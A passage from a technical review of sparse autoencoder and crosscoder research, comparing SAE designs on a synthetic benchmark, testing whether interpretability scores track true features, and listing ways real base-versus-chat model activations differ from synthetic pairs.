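| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79.2% |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 79.5% |
| L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 83.5% |

The standard deviations across seeds are below 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the large gaps. Researchers can also use the benchmark to check the scores they use to evaluate sparse autoencoders on language models, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does.

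### Five findings from language models

Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents on the synthetic data, although they explain less variance than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matching Pursuit SAEs. The pattern is similar in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs on language models, where Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse on the usual proxy scores but much better on tests of whether latents separate different concepts.

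The synthetic result may overstate how well Matryoshka SAEs work. The generator has 128 trees, and the first group in the Matryoshka SAE has exactly 128 latents. Nobody could arrange such a match for a real model. Matryoshka SAEs also led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, but those data again had 128 trees. Changing the number of trees without changing the groups would show how much the match matters.

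*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by another team, reports a different ranking on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.64 on a related measure of direction match, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit on active latents applies to each sample or to the whole batch, so training settings probably explain much of the twofold gap between them. The team reused settings from its own synthetic experiments. Even when results differ little between seeds, then, the ranking may change with the training settings.

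Matching Pursuit, by contrast, has the best reconstruction and the lowest F1. Chanin had already seen this pattern on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, using SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on 300 million tokens. Matching Pursuit explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka at both sparsity levels tested, but its latents were worse at detecting concepts across more than 140 datasets and showed more absorption. Chanin calls this "not a rigorous analysis", and it covers only a few SAEs, but it agrees with the synthetic benchmark on both reconstruction and latent quality.

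The synthetic benchmark matches language-model results less closely on the finding that SAEs make poor probes, or concept detectors. On the synthetic data, logistic regression trained on labelled activations reached an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs on language models did not consistently beat simple baselines. But the benchmark scores individual latents learned without labels, while the language-model tests train a classifier on selected latents. The language-model finding is also disputed. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) say in *Shaped SAEs* that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the criticism, although their own gains on the datasets from those tests were marginal.

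On both synthetic data and language models, SAEs with more active latents per sample have higher recall and lower precision. Almost any detector shows this trade-off when it fires more readily, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the generator is realistic.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU did better with 20 active latents than with 25, even though about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active in an average sample. Decode Research attributes this to absorption. If one latent represents both a parent feature and its child, a sample needs fewer active latents than features, and any extra latents fire where they shouldn't. Even a researcher who knew the true number of active features in a language model could therefore choose the wrong number of active latents.

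Finally, BatchTopK and JumpReLU score almost the same on the synthetic benchmark, and researchers regard both as among the best designs for language models. This similarity is informative because the synthetic scores vary so little between seeds. Similar scores on language models are harder to interpret because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso complain, SAEBench is too noisy to show small differences.

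These agreements show that a generator with linear features can reproduce several findings from real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew all five findings when they published the benchmark, so the agreements aren't successful predictions. The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit is the best evidence of the five. It involves a conflict between two scores, and it persisted when they varied the correlations, frequencies and tree depth, so it probably isn't a result of careful tuning.

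### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

The benchmark results also suggest that Matching Pursuit may reconstruct well because it makes use of overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its F1 and direction match fell.

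The synthetic pair worked out by hand earlier shows how this can happen. Model A's activation was (2.6, −0.8), made of French at strength 2 and refusal at strength 1. Suppose that a Matching Pursuit SAE has already learned all four true directions and may pick three latents:

| Step | Latent picked | Strength assigned | True strength | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 2.60 | 2 | 0.64 |
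| 2 | Refusal | 0.64 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Question | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect, but it uses the question latent even though the text contains no question. The first step gave the French latent too much strength because the refusal latent points partly the same way, and the question latent cancelled the excess. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step leaves a remainder at right angles to the latent just picked, so the error keeps falling. An ordinary SAE sets all its strengths in one pass, so it can't choose a latent to correct the error left by the others.

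The remainder is easier to reduce in fewer dimensions, because some latent is more likely to lie close to it. A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, is that 25 steps with 4,096 random latents would remove about two-thirds of the squared length of a random vector containing no features in 256 dimensions, but less than a fifth in 1,536.

The Gemma result fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because nobody can change the overlap in a trained model without changing anything else. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also suggests, but does not show, that Matching Pursuit may learn duplicates of a feature to fit noise. A fairly direct test would compare Matching Pursuit with BatchTopK on random vectors that have the same average and covariance as Gemma's activations. If Matching Pursuit's advantage were as large on these as on real activations,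 it would probably not come from finding Gemma's features. Comparing models of different widths would also help, since the advantage should shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest more broadly that expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin co-authored, provides a counterexample. Like Matching Pursuit, its BeFOND design computes latents over several steps. But BeFOND adjusts all the latents together, so evidence for one can reduce the support for an overlapping one. In the example above, Matching Pursuit never went back to lower the French latent.

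BeFOND recovered features better than ordinary SAEs on the synthetic data, and its advantage grew with the overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat every design in the comparison, both at detecting concepts with single latents and at keeping concepts separate. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns rare features, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a more expressive encoder doesn't have to overfit, on synthetic data or in a language model.

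### Improvements found on the benchmark

BeFOND is also a design whose advantage on synthetic data carried over to a language model. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes another attempt, which has so far gone less well. Chanin left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on the benchmark. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional human input.

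One change made the encoder correct the latent strengths once after the usual first pass, using the reconstruction error. The correction worked best on synthetic data at a weight of 0.3, but at that weight it "seems to break" on language models. At lower weights, Chanin couldn't tell any benefit from noise. Most of the other changes remain unconfirmed because testing one properly on language models takes many SAEs to average out the noise, which can cost more than $1,000.

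Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one synthetic model, and plans a set of models with different properties. Meanwhile, a commenter's Claude agents had reached 0.989, higher than the logistic regression, by switching off latents whose removal would not hurt the reconstruction. That method hasn't been tested on a language model either. SAE improvements found by trying hundreds of ideas on one generator will probably shrink on another generator, and are even more likely to shrink on Gemma.

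### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that each feature has its own direction, and the benchmark's generator guarantees this. They argue that an SAE that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumption may not hold.

The argument works only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one in other respects. Chanin says the difficulty was intentional. By the paper's calculation, the benchmark's features overlap considerably more than trillions of features would in a large modern model. Sibling features in the trees are also always mutually exclusive, which is unlikely in language, since a text can mention both a dog and a bird. An SAE could fail because of these settings and still do well on a less extreme model.

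It is also unclear what counts as failure. The L1 SAE had an F1 of only 0.56, yet L1 dictionaries trained on Claude have found many readable latents. No design recovered the features perfectly, but part of the shortfall comes from the size of the dictionary. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, to rule out encoder errors, its direction match was still only about 0.87. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that recovering features cleanly with too few latents is the problem SAEs need to solve. That is a fair goal, but an SAE that falls short of it can still be useful on a language model.

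A failure would be more informative on an easier generator, with independent features, little overlap and a latent for every feature. Researchers could then add one difficulty at a time and see which ones make each design fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso vary several settings separately, but they start from the difficult version.

Success on the benchmark doesn't imply success on a language model, even if the synthetic task is harder in some ways. The best design can depend on a benchmark setting that nobody knows how to match to a real model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more, the L1 SAE went from matching the true feature directions worst to matching them best. Because every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, an SAE could recover all of them and still split up a concept, such as colour, that a real model arranges in a circle.

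## Whether the scores used on real models track true features

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers use substitute scores to check whether synthetic results hold there, such as how accurately a dictionary rebuilds the activations or how easily another model can describe its latents. Two papers from 2026 test these scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compare trained SAEs with partly random ones in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Chanin checks whether the scores rise and fall with how well SAEs recover known synthetic features in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

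### High reconstruction with few features recovered

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 per sample, with strengths around 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with 20 active per sample, so its size and sparsity matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

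| Feature frequencies | SAE | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK | 67% | 3 (0.1%) |
| All equal | JumpReLU | 67% | 3 (0.1%) |
| Widely varied | BatchTopK | 71% | 297 (9%) |
| Widely varied | JumpReLU | 71% | 225 (7%) |

In the varied setting, feature frequencies ranged from one sample in 16 to one in about 300,000, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features.

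Variance explained is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. It can be high even when most features are missing, because a few common features can carry most of the variance. Here is an invented example with 100 features at right angles, each with strength 1 when active. A feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens adds p(1 − p) to the variance:

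| Features | Frequency | Variance from each | Total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 common | 20% | 0.16 | 1.60 | 78% |
| 90 rare | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.45 | 22% |

A dictionary with perfect latents for the 10 common features and none for the rest explains 78% of the variance while missing 90% of the features. Learning 10 of the rare features would double the number recovered but raise the variance explained by less than three percentage points.

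The same arithmetic explains much of the result in the varied setting, where the most common 9% of features carry nearly 60% of the variance, but not the result in the equal setting, where three features carry only 0.1%. The equal-setting result is probably due to having so many latents, 3,200, in only 100 dimensions. By a rough estimate like the earlier one for Matching Pursuit, picking 20 of 3,200 random directions one at a time would remove almost nine-tenths of the squared length of any vector in that space. An SAE's encoder picks latents less effectively, but it could still reach 67% with latents that resemble none of the features.

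A single direction can also dominate the variance of a language model's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs that handle the direction of greatest variance separately, so the dictionary reconstructs only the rest. This made the most important latents easier to describe in GPT-2 and three Pythia models, but harder in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

### Was the synthetic task too hard?

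The synthetic setting has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, about four and a half times as many per dimension as SynthSAEBench, so interference between features is severe. By a rough estimate that is not in the paper, even if an encoder used the true directions, about 40 absent features would appear at least as strong on each sample as a typical feature that was present. Failure in this setting may therefore be weak evidence about Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions.

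But a fourth design, TopK, recovered the features much better than the other three, so the task wasn't impossible. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding the correlations found in real networks would make the task harder.

Other work finds the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features that systematically occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary, and the typical cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7. The SAEs also activated about ten times as many latents as there were active features, which makes the good reconstruction less surprising. Zhang, Wang and Wang conclude from a theoretical analysis that standard SAEs generally fail to recover true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

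### Three partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents and three kinds of restricted SAE on the same 500 million tokens:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
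- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so training can change only the thresholds at which latents fire and what they write.

The SAEs were compared on three kinds of test. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each latent from examples, then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. For probing, a simple classifier tried to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent. For causal editing, latent values were moved from one word to another. For example, moving the values of the latents for country from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

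The best random baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. On probing, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. No one baseline was best at everything, however, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
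| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Match" therefore slightly overstates the result. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The gaps are still small, given how much of the other dictionaries is random.

The causal editing results on Llama are hard to interpret because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. One frozen decoder explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The baselines therefore come close to the trained SAE largely because the trained SAE's edits barely work either.

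### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can turn partly towards features. Each latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If a feature is at right angles to that direction, the latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is nearly thirty times the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment after training.

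A similarity of 0.6 would not have counted as recovery in the synthetic experiment, so the soft-frozen decoder's good scores may only show that these tests tolerate rough directions. Requiring each decoder direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction limits its possible similarity with a feature to about 0.31. Under this stricter limit, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

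The frozen decoder has a different advantage, because its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, so a random decoder can't lower them directly. The frozen encoder is the harder test of these two scores, and it did worse on both, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

Another control randomises the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on untrained language models had latents about as interpretable as those of SAEs trained on real ones. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence of anything the model learned. The latents from untrained models were not necessarily spurious, though. An untrained model still gives different words different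 activations, so a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe and may correctly reflect them.

### Synthetic SAEs of known quality

Chanin's audit is more direct because it uses synthetic SAEs whose recovery of true features can be calculated. It covers 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, in five designs, each at seven levels of sparsity. Three deliberately degraded SAEs serve as the lower reference point. Two have random weights, and one has a shuffled decoder, so each latent writes another latent's direction. The upper reference point is an oracle with the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features.

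The audit uses synthetic versions of three scores from SAEBench. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict whether a feature is present. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for detecting one class and checks whether this harms that class's detector more than the detectors for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one that uses gender to predict profession, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for gender are switched off.

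The next table gives the rank correlation between each score and the SAEs' direction match with the true features. A correlation of 1 means the two measures put the SAEs in the same order. The last column is a control that uses features too rare to expect the dictionary to learn, so a good score should show no correlation there.

| Score | Latents used | Common features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
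| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing tracked recovery best, although it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 latents, nearly all trained SAEs detected single common features with more than 99% accuracy, but their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to recovery. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features fired.

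This audit does not cover interpretability or causal editing, because synthetic features have no text to describe and no facts to edit. Two of the three scores in the random-baseline tests therefore have not been checked against true features.

Sparse probing's good result here can be consistent with its high scores for frozen dictionaries in Gemma, because the correlations only compare normally trained SAEs with one another. A score can rank those SAEs in roughly the right order and still be high for a dictionary that recovers very little. Researchers could settle this by training the frozen baselines on SynthSAEBench and comparing each baseline's probing score with its direction match, but neither paper reports that experiment.

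### Shuffled decoders and noise in Gemma

Chanin also applied two of the degraded controls to a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Sparse probing | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

A fully random SAE did worse on all six scores in the audit, so these scores reflect training of some kind. But shuffling the decoder made no difference to the scores for sparse probing, a larger variant of it, or interpretability.

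This matters for crosscoders because the decoder determines whether a latent counts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken's two crosscoders for Llama and Qwen had equal interpretability scores. Shuffling either crosscoder's decoder vectors among its latents should leave that score unchanged but would give many latents the wrong relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score uses the decoder, and running it on a shuffled decoder would be an easy check. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines could also be applied to crosscoders, but they have not run those experiments.

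The scores are also noisy. Chanin scored the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run of each to distinguish them. The required difference was 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for causal editing. The headline gap of 0.03 between trained and random dictionaries on probing would be too small to establish from one run of each, but Korznikov and colleagues used three.

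Training adds to the noise, because SAEs with the same design differ by chance. The audit includes four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for each seed.

SCR and TPP have a more basic fault. When computed with 500 latents, both scores fell as Gemma SAEs trained, so they would rank an untrained SAE highest.

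### Hidden advantages and misleading ones

A design that recovers more features on synthetic data may therefore look no better on a language model, even if it is. TopK's frozen versions came close to the fully trained one on Gemma, as with the other designs, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its synthetic advantage was an artifact of a simplified setup. But if these scores can't show whether a dictionary has found true features, they can't show that TopK's advantage disappeared. They also can't show that the improvements Claude found on SynthSAEBench disappear on language models, where most of them remain unconfirmed.

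A design can score better on a language model without learning better features. For example, it could raise its interpretability score by learning more latents for single words, which are easy to describe, and fewer for abstract concepts. If it also does well on synthetic data, the two results may have different causes, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

A more convincing comparison would use a score that tracks recovery of true features on synthetic data and falls clearly for frozen baselines on real data. Sparse probing meets the first condition reasonably well but the second only weakly. Its larger variant uses 113 datasets instead of five and is much less noisy, so it would be a good choice for repeating the frozen-baseline tests.

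### Sharper tests and uses without true features

Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a test by Makelov and colleagues that measures whether editing a few latents can control the model's answer. The test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the next word should be "Mary". A dictionary with a frozen decoder did much worse on it than trained ones.

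Labelled data can help too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to concepts that people have marked in images. Its matching scores were much lower for an untrained SAE than for trained ones, while one existing score was higher for the untrained SAE. This approach needs a list of concepts in advance, so it can't show whether an SAE has found a concept that isn't on the list.

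Comparing training runs requires no labels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well the dictionaries and activations of two SAEs agree, and Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs share only about 30% of their latents. Low agreement is a warning that the latents may not match true features, though two small dictionaries could each recover a different set of them. Two runs could also agree without recovering the true features, if both combine the same features in the same way.

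Another reply is that many uses of SAEs don't require true features. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses latents as evidence for predictions about clinical trials. A latent's name must fit the text and the latent must be connected with the outcome, but the language model doesn't need to have a matching feature. The paper's comparison also suggests a stricter test of names, which is to score latents on passages written for a different latent's name. Accuracy on these passages was 2–4% for the SAE but 36–66% for individual neurons and random directions, which are active on almost any text.

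This reply works when an auditor treats the exclusive latents in a model diff as leads and tests each one by steering, because that doesn't require the latents to be true features. But a count of exclusive latents is a meaningful estimate of how much fine-tuning changed the model only if latents correspond to features.

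## What real model pairs contain that synthetic pairs leave out

The synthetic generators described so far produce activations by summing feature directions, sometimes with a little noise. Real activations come from a model reading a particular text in a particular format, and they contain more than a short sum of directions. The table lists what the synthetic model pairs leave out, except for feature hierarchies and changes in when features fire together, which were covered earlier. "Shown" means researchers have observed the effect in a real diff. "Inferred" means real models depart from the synthetic pairs' assumption, but nobody has measured how this affects a diff.

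| Synthetic pairs | Real pairs | Likely effect on a diff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of similar length | A few are up to ten times as long as the median | A few tokens dominate training, or researchers exclude them | inferred |
| Both models on the same scale | Longer activations in the chat model | The histogram moves towards the chat side | shown |
| No text or format | Chat markers, and a mix of web and chat text | Format and mix affect which exclusive latents appear | shown |
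| Identical samples for both models | Different tokenisers | Some latents reflect how each model splits words | inferred |
| Almost no noise | 12–24% of variance unexplained | Some differences appear in no latent | shown |
| One direction per feature | Some features may need several dimensions | One change is spread over several latents | inferred |
| Independent samples | Neighbouring tokens share content | Lasting differences are split up or missed | inferred |
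| All structure comes from planted features | Untrained networks also give readable latents | Some shared latents reflect only the text | inferred |
| No later layers | Later layers may use a feature differently | The change is invisible | inferred |

### Activation lengths

Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen3-8B that were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token of a text. Their toy model has no such outliers. By a rough estimate, when 20 concepts are active, almost none of its activations would be even twice as long as the median.

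Long activations contribute disproportionately to the loss because it uses squared error. If a crosscoder misses the same proportion of every activation, an activation ten times as long as another adds 100 times as much to the loss. If one token in every 1,024 had an activation ten times as long as the rest, those tokens would account for about 9% of the reconstruction loss.

Researchers deal with this by leaving those activations out. Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Kissane and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, dropped the first token of every sequence because they feared it would destabilise training or waste latents. Both choices are sensible, but a crosscoder can't learn a difference that occurs only on excluded tokens. This may be a problem at the start of a text,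 since the Activation Difference Lens detected narrow fine-tuning from the first five tokens alone.

Real model pairs can also differ in the overall length of their activations. Gemma's chat model has longer activations than its base model, which shifts the histogram of decoder norms towards the chat side. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to the same median length, but this doesn't correct for an increase that affects some representations more than others.

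Suppose chat-tuning makes half of the features 1.5 times as strong and leaves the rest unchanged. If all features contribute equally, activations become about 27% longer. The amplified features then have a relative decoder norm of 0.60 on the chat side, and the unchanged ones have 0.50. Rescaling both models' activations to the same length lowers these values to 0.54 and 0.44, so the unchanged features look as though fine-tuning weakened them. These values are all far from 0 and 1, so this would mainly affect diffs with loose cut-offs.

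### Templates and training text

A synthetic pair has no text, so its designers set the feature frequencies directly. For a real pair, researchers have to choose the text and its format, and no format is neutral between a base model and its chat version. If they use the official chat template, the base model has to process markers it never learned, and part of the diff may only reflect its response to those markers. If they leave the template out, the chat model is outside its usual format, and features that depend on the markers cannot activate.

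Two-thirds of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had at least a third of their activations on chat-template tokens. Minder and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Kissane and colleagues, who avoided the template, found a smaller share of chat-only latents. Theirs made up 1.6% of the dictionary, compared with 4.3% in the larger L1 crosscoder trained with the template. The difference in dictionary size could also contribute, so the effect of the template alone is unknown. Training two otherwise identical crosscoders, one with the template and one without, would measure it.

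The mix of texts also affects the number of exclusive latents, as the earlier test on Claude without chat transcripts showed. Both Gemma projects and the Llama–Qwen diff used half web text and half chat. In the earlier estimate of competition between latents, an exclusive feature had to fire on 10 in every 10,000 tokens to get a latent. A refusal feature that fires on 15 in every 10,000 chat tokens, and never on web text, would fire on only 7.5 in every 10,000 tokens of an even mix, too few to get one. If 80% of the text were chat, it would fire on 12 and get a latent, even though neither model had changed.

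The chat half of these datasets also came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Minder and colleagues point out that Gemma did not write the replies in it, so they are unusual text for Gemma. A difference that appears mainly when a model continues its own writing could therefore be rare in the training data. Kassem and colleagues reduced this problem by including both models' own answers.

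### Matching tokens between models

Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to decide which activations to pair. For example, "1989" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. Their algorithm compares the text of the current tokens. If they differ, it adds the next token on the side with the shorter text and compares again. Once the texts match, it pairs the activations at the last token of each side. In this example, it pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

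In a test on 1,000 texts, the algorithm aligned 99.2% for Llama and Qwen and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. The failures were mostly chats, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks. When a match fails, the algorithm keeps the pairs it has already found and discards the rest of the text. Because failures are rare, the discarded text probably has little effect on the diff.

But the 99% figure measures whether the words match, not whether the two activations represent the same things. The activation at "9" may contain information about a lone digit, which we wouldn't expect in the activation at "1989". A crosscoder could represent this information with an exclusive latent that reflects only the difference in tokenisation. Researchers could check for this by testing whether exclusive latents fire unusually often where the algorithm combined several tokens.

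The algorithm also skips whitespace and special tokens, which include many of the markers in chat templates. Latents that fire only on those markers therefore can't appear in the Llama–Qwen diff.

### What the dictionary misses

The real crosscoders left between 12% and 24% of the variance unexplained, including 18% for Llama and Qwen and about 22% for the Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy model, noise makes up well under 2% of the squared length of activations, so a perfect crosscoder could explain almost all of the variance. Anything a toy crosscoder misses besides noise is a planted feature, which the researchers can look up.

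On a real pair, a diff consists of the latents' decoder vectors and the tokens on which they fire. The reconstruction error, ε, is whatever the latents did not write, so an auditor could read every latent and still learn nothing about a difference that lies in it. The true difference between the two activations is

xᴬ − xᴮ = (x̂ᴬ − x̂ᴮ) + (εᴬ − εᴮ)

and the diff shows only the first bracket. That can be a poor account of the difference even if the crosscoder reconstructs each model well. Say that each model's activations have a variance of 100, the difference between them has a variance of 5, and each error has a variance of 18. If the two errors are unrelated, the second bracket has a variance of 36, seven times that of the difference the researchers want to explain. If the errors are identical, they cancel. Explained variance for each model separately can't distinguish these cases, but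 researchers could easily report it for the difference as well.

In Gemma, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contains part of the difference between the base and chat models. When Minder and colleagues turned the base model into a chat model, the error closed about as much of the gap over full responses as the reconstruction did. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the error closed less than half as much as the reconstruction did. The crosscoder's latents therefore seem to capture how a chat model begins a reply much better than how it continues.

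A larger SAE may not recover everything in a model's activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from each activation to its error predicted about half of the error vector on average, with a range of 15% to 72%. They call the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

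The nonlinear error affected the language model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on this error, it had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents than an SAE trained on the linear part. If fine-tuning changes something in the nonlinear error, a larger crosscoder probably won't reveal it. This is an inference from SAEs trained on one model, and repeating the analysis on a crosscoder's two errors would test it.

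### Features with more than one dimension

In the synthetic model pairs of Jiralerspong and Bricken, each concept is a single direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) identifies concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that appear to need two dimensions, including the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations like counting forward from a given day.

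A crosscoder can reconstruct the circle of days of the week with one latent per day, but the latents don't show that the days belong together. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, about 51 degrees apart, and fine-tuning moves Saturday to within 10 degrees of Sunday. The Saturday latent's two decoder vectors would have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A researcher would see one shared latent whose direction had changed somewhat, and could easily miss that the fine-tuned model hardly distinguishes Saturday from Sunday. A circular concept that only one model has could also be counted as seven exclusive latents.

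Language models may not actually represent weekdays as a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the question using natural text. It takes excerpts that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days in turn. This helps separate a position between two days on the ring from a shift caused by the preceding text. If weekdays turn out to be separate directions, one latent per day would describe them correctly, and this example would no longer count against the toy models.

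### Content that persists across tokens

The synthetic generators draw each sample independently, and crosscoders also treat each token separately during training. But consecutive tokens in real text have a lot in common. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the next token's activation. Part of this is automatic, since 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector in a space as large as Gemma 2 2B's. The rest reflects real overlap in content. The paper also found that activations occupy more dimensions later in the text.

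They then split Gemma's activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of equal energy, and compared both with the latents of ordinary SAEs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the latents scored about 0.54 with the fast part and 0.36 with the slow part. In stories, SAE latents mostly grouped tokens by word rather than by the event they belonged to.

This could hide the kind of difference that fine-tuning might produce. For example, a chat model may represent throughout a reply that it is speaking as an assistant. A crosscoder could split this representation into many latents tied to particular words, or miss it altogether. If it learned a single latent instead, that latent would fire on hundreds of tokens in a row and so be dense, even if the crosscoder had plenty of latents. This could also help explain the high density of exclusive latents, but no generator with independent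 samples can test that explanation.

Overlap between tokens also makes the training data less varied than their size suggests. The Llama–Qwen crosscoder trained on 100 million pairs of activations, which came from only 200,000 passages of 500 tokens. A topic that comes up in one passage in 10,000 would appear in about 20 of them. The toy crosscoders trained on pairs that were all independent, so they have a larger advantage on rare features than the raw numbers imply.

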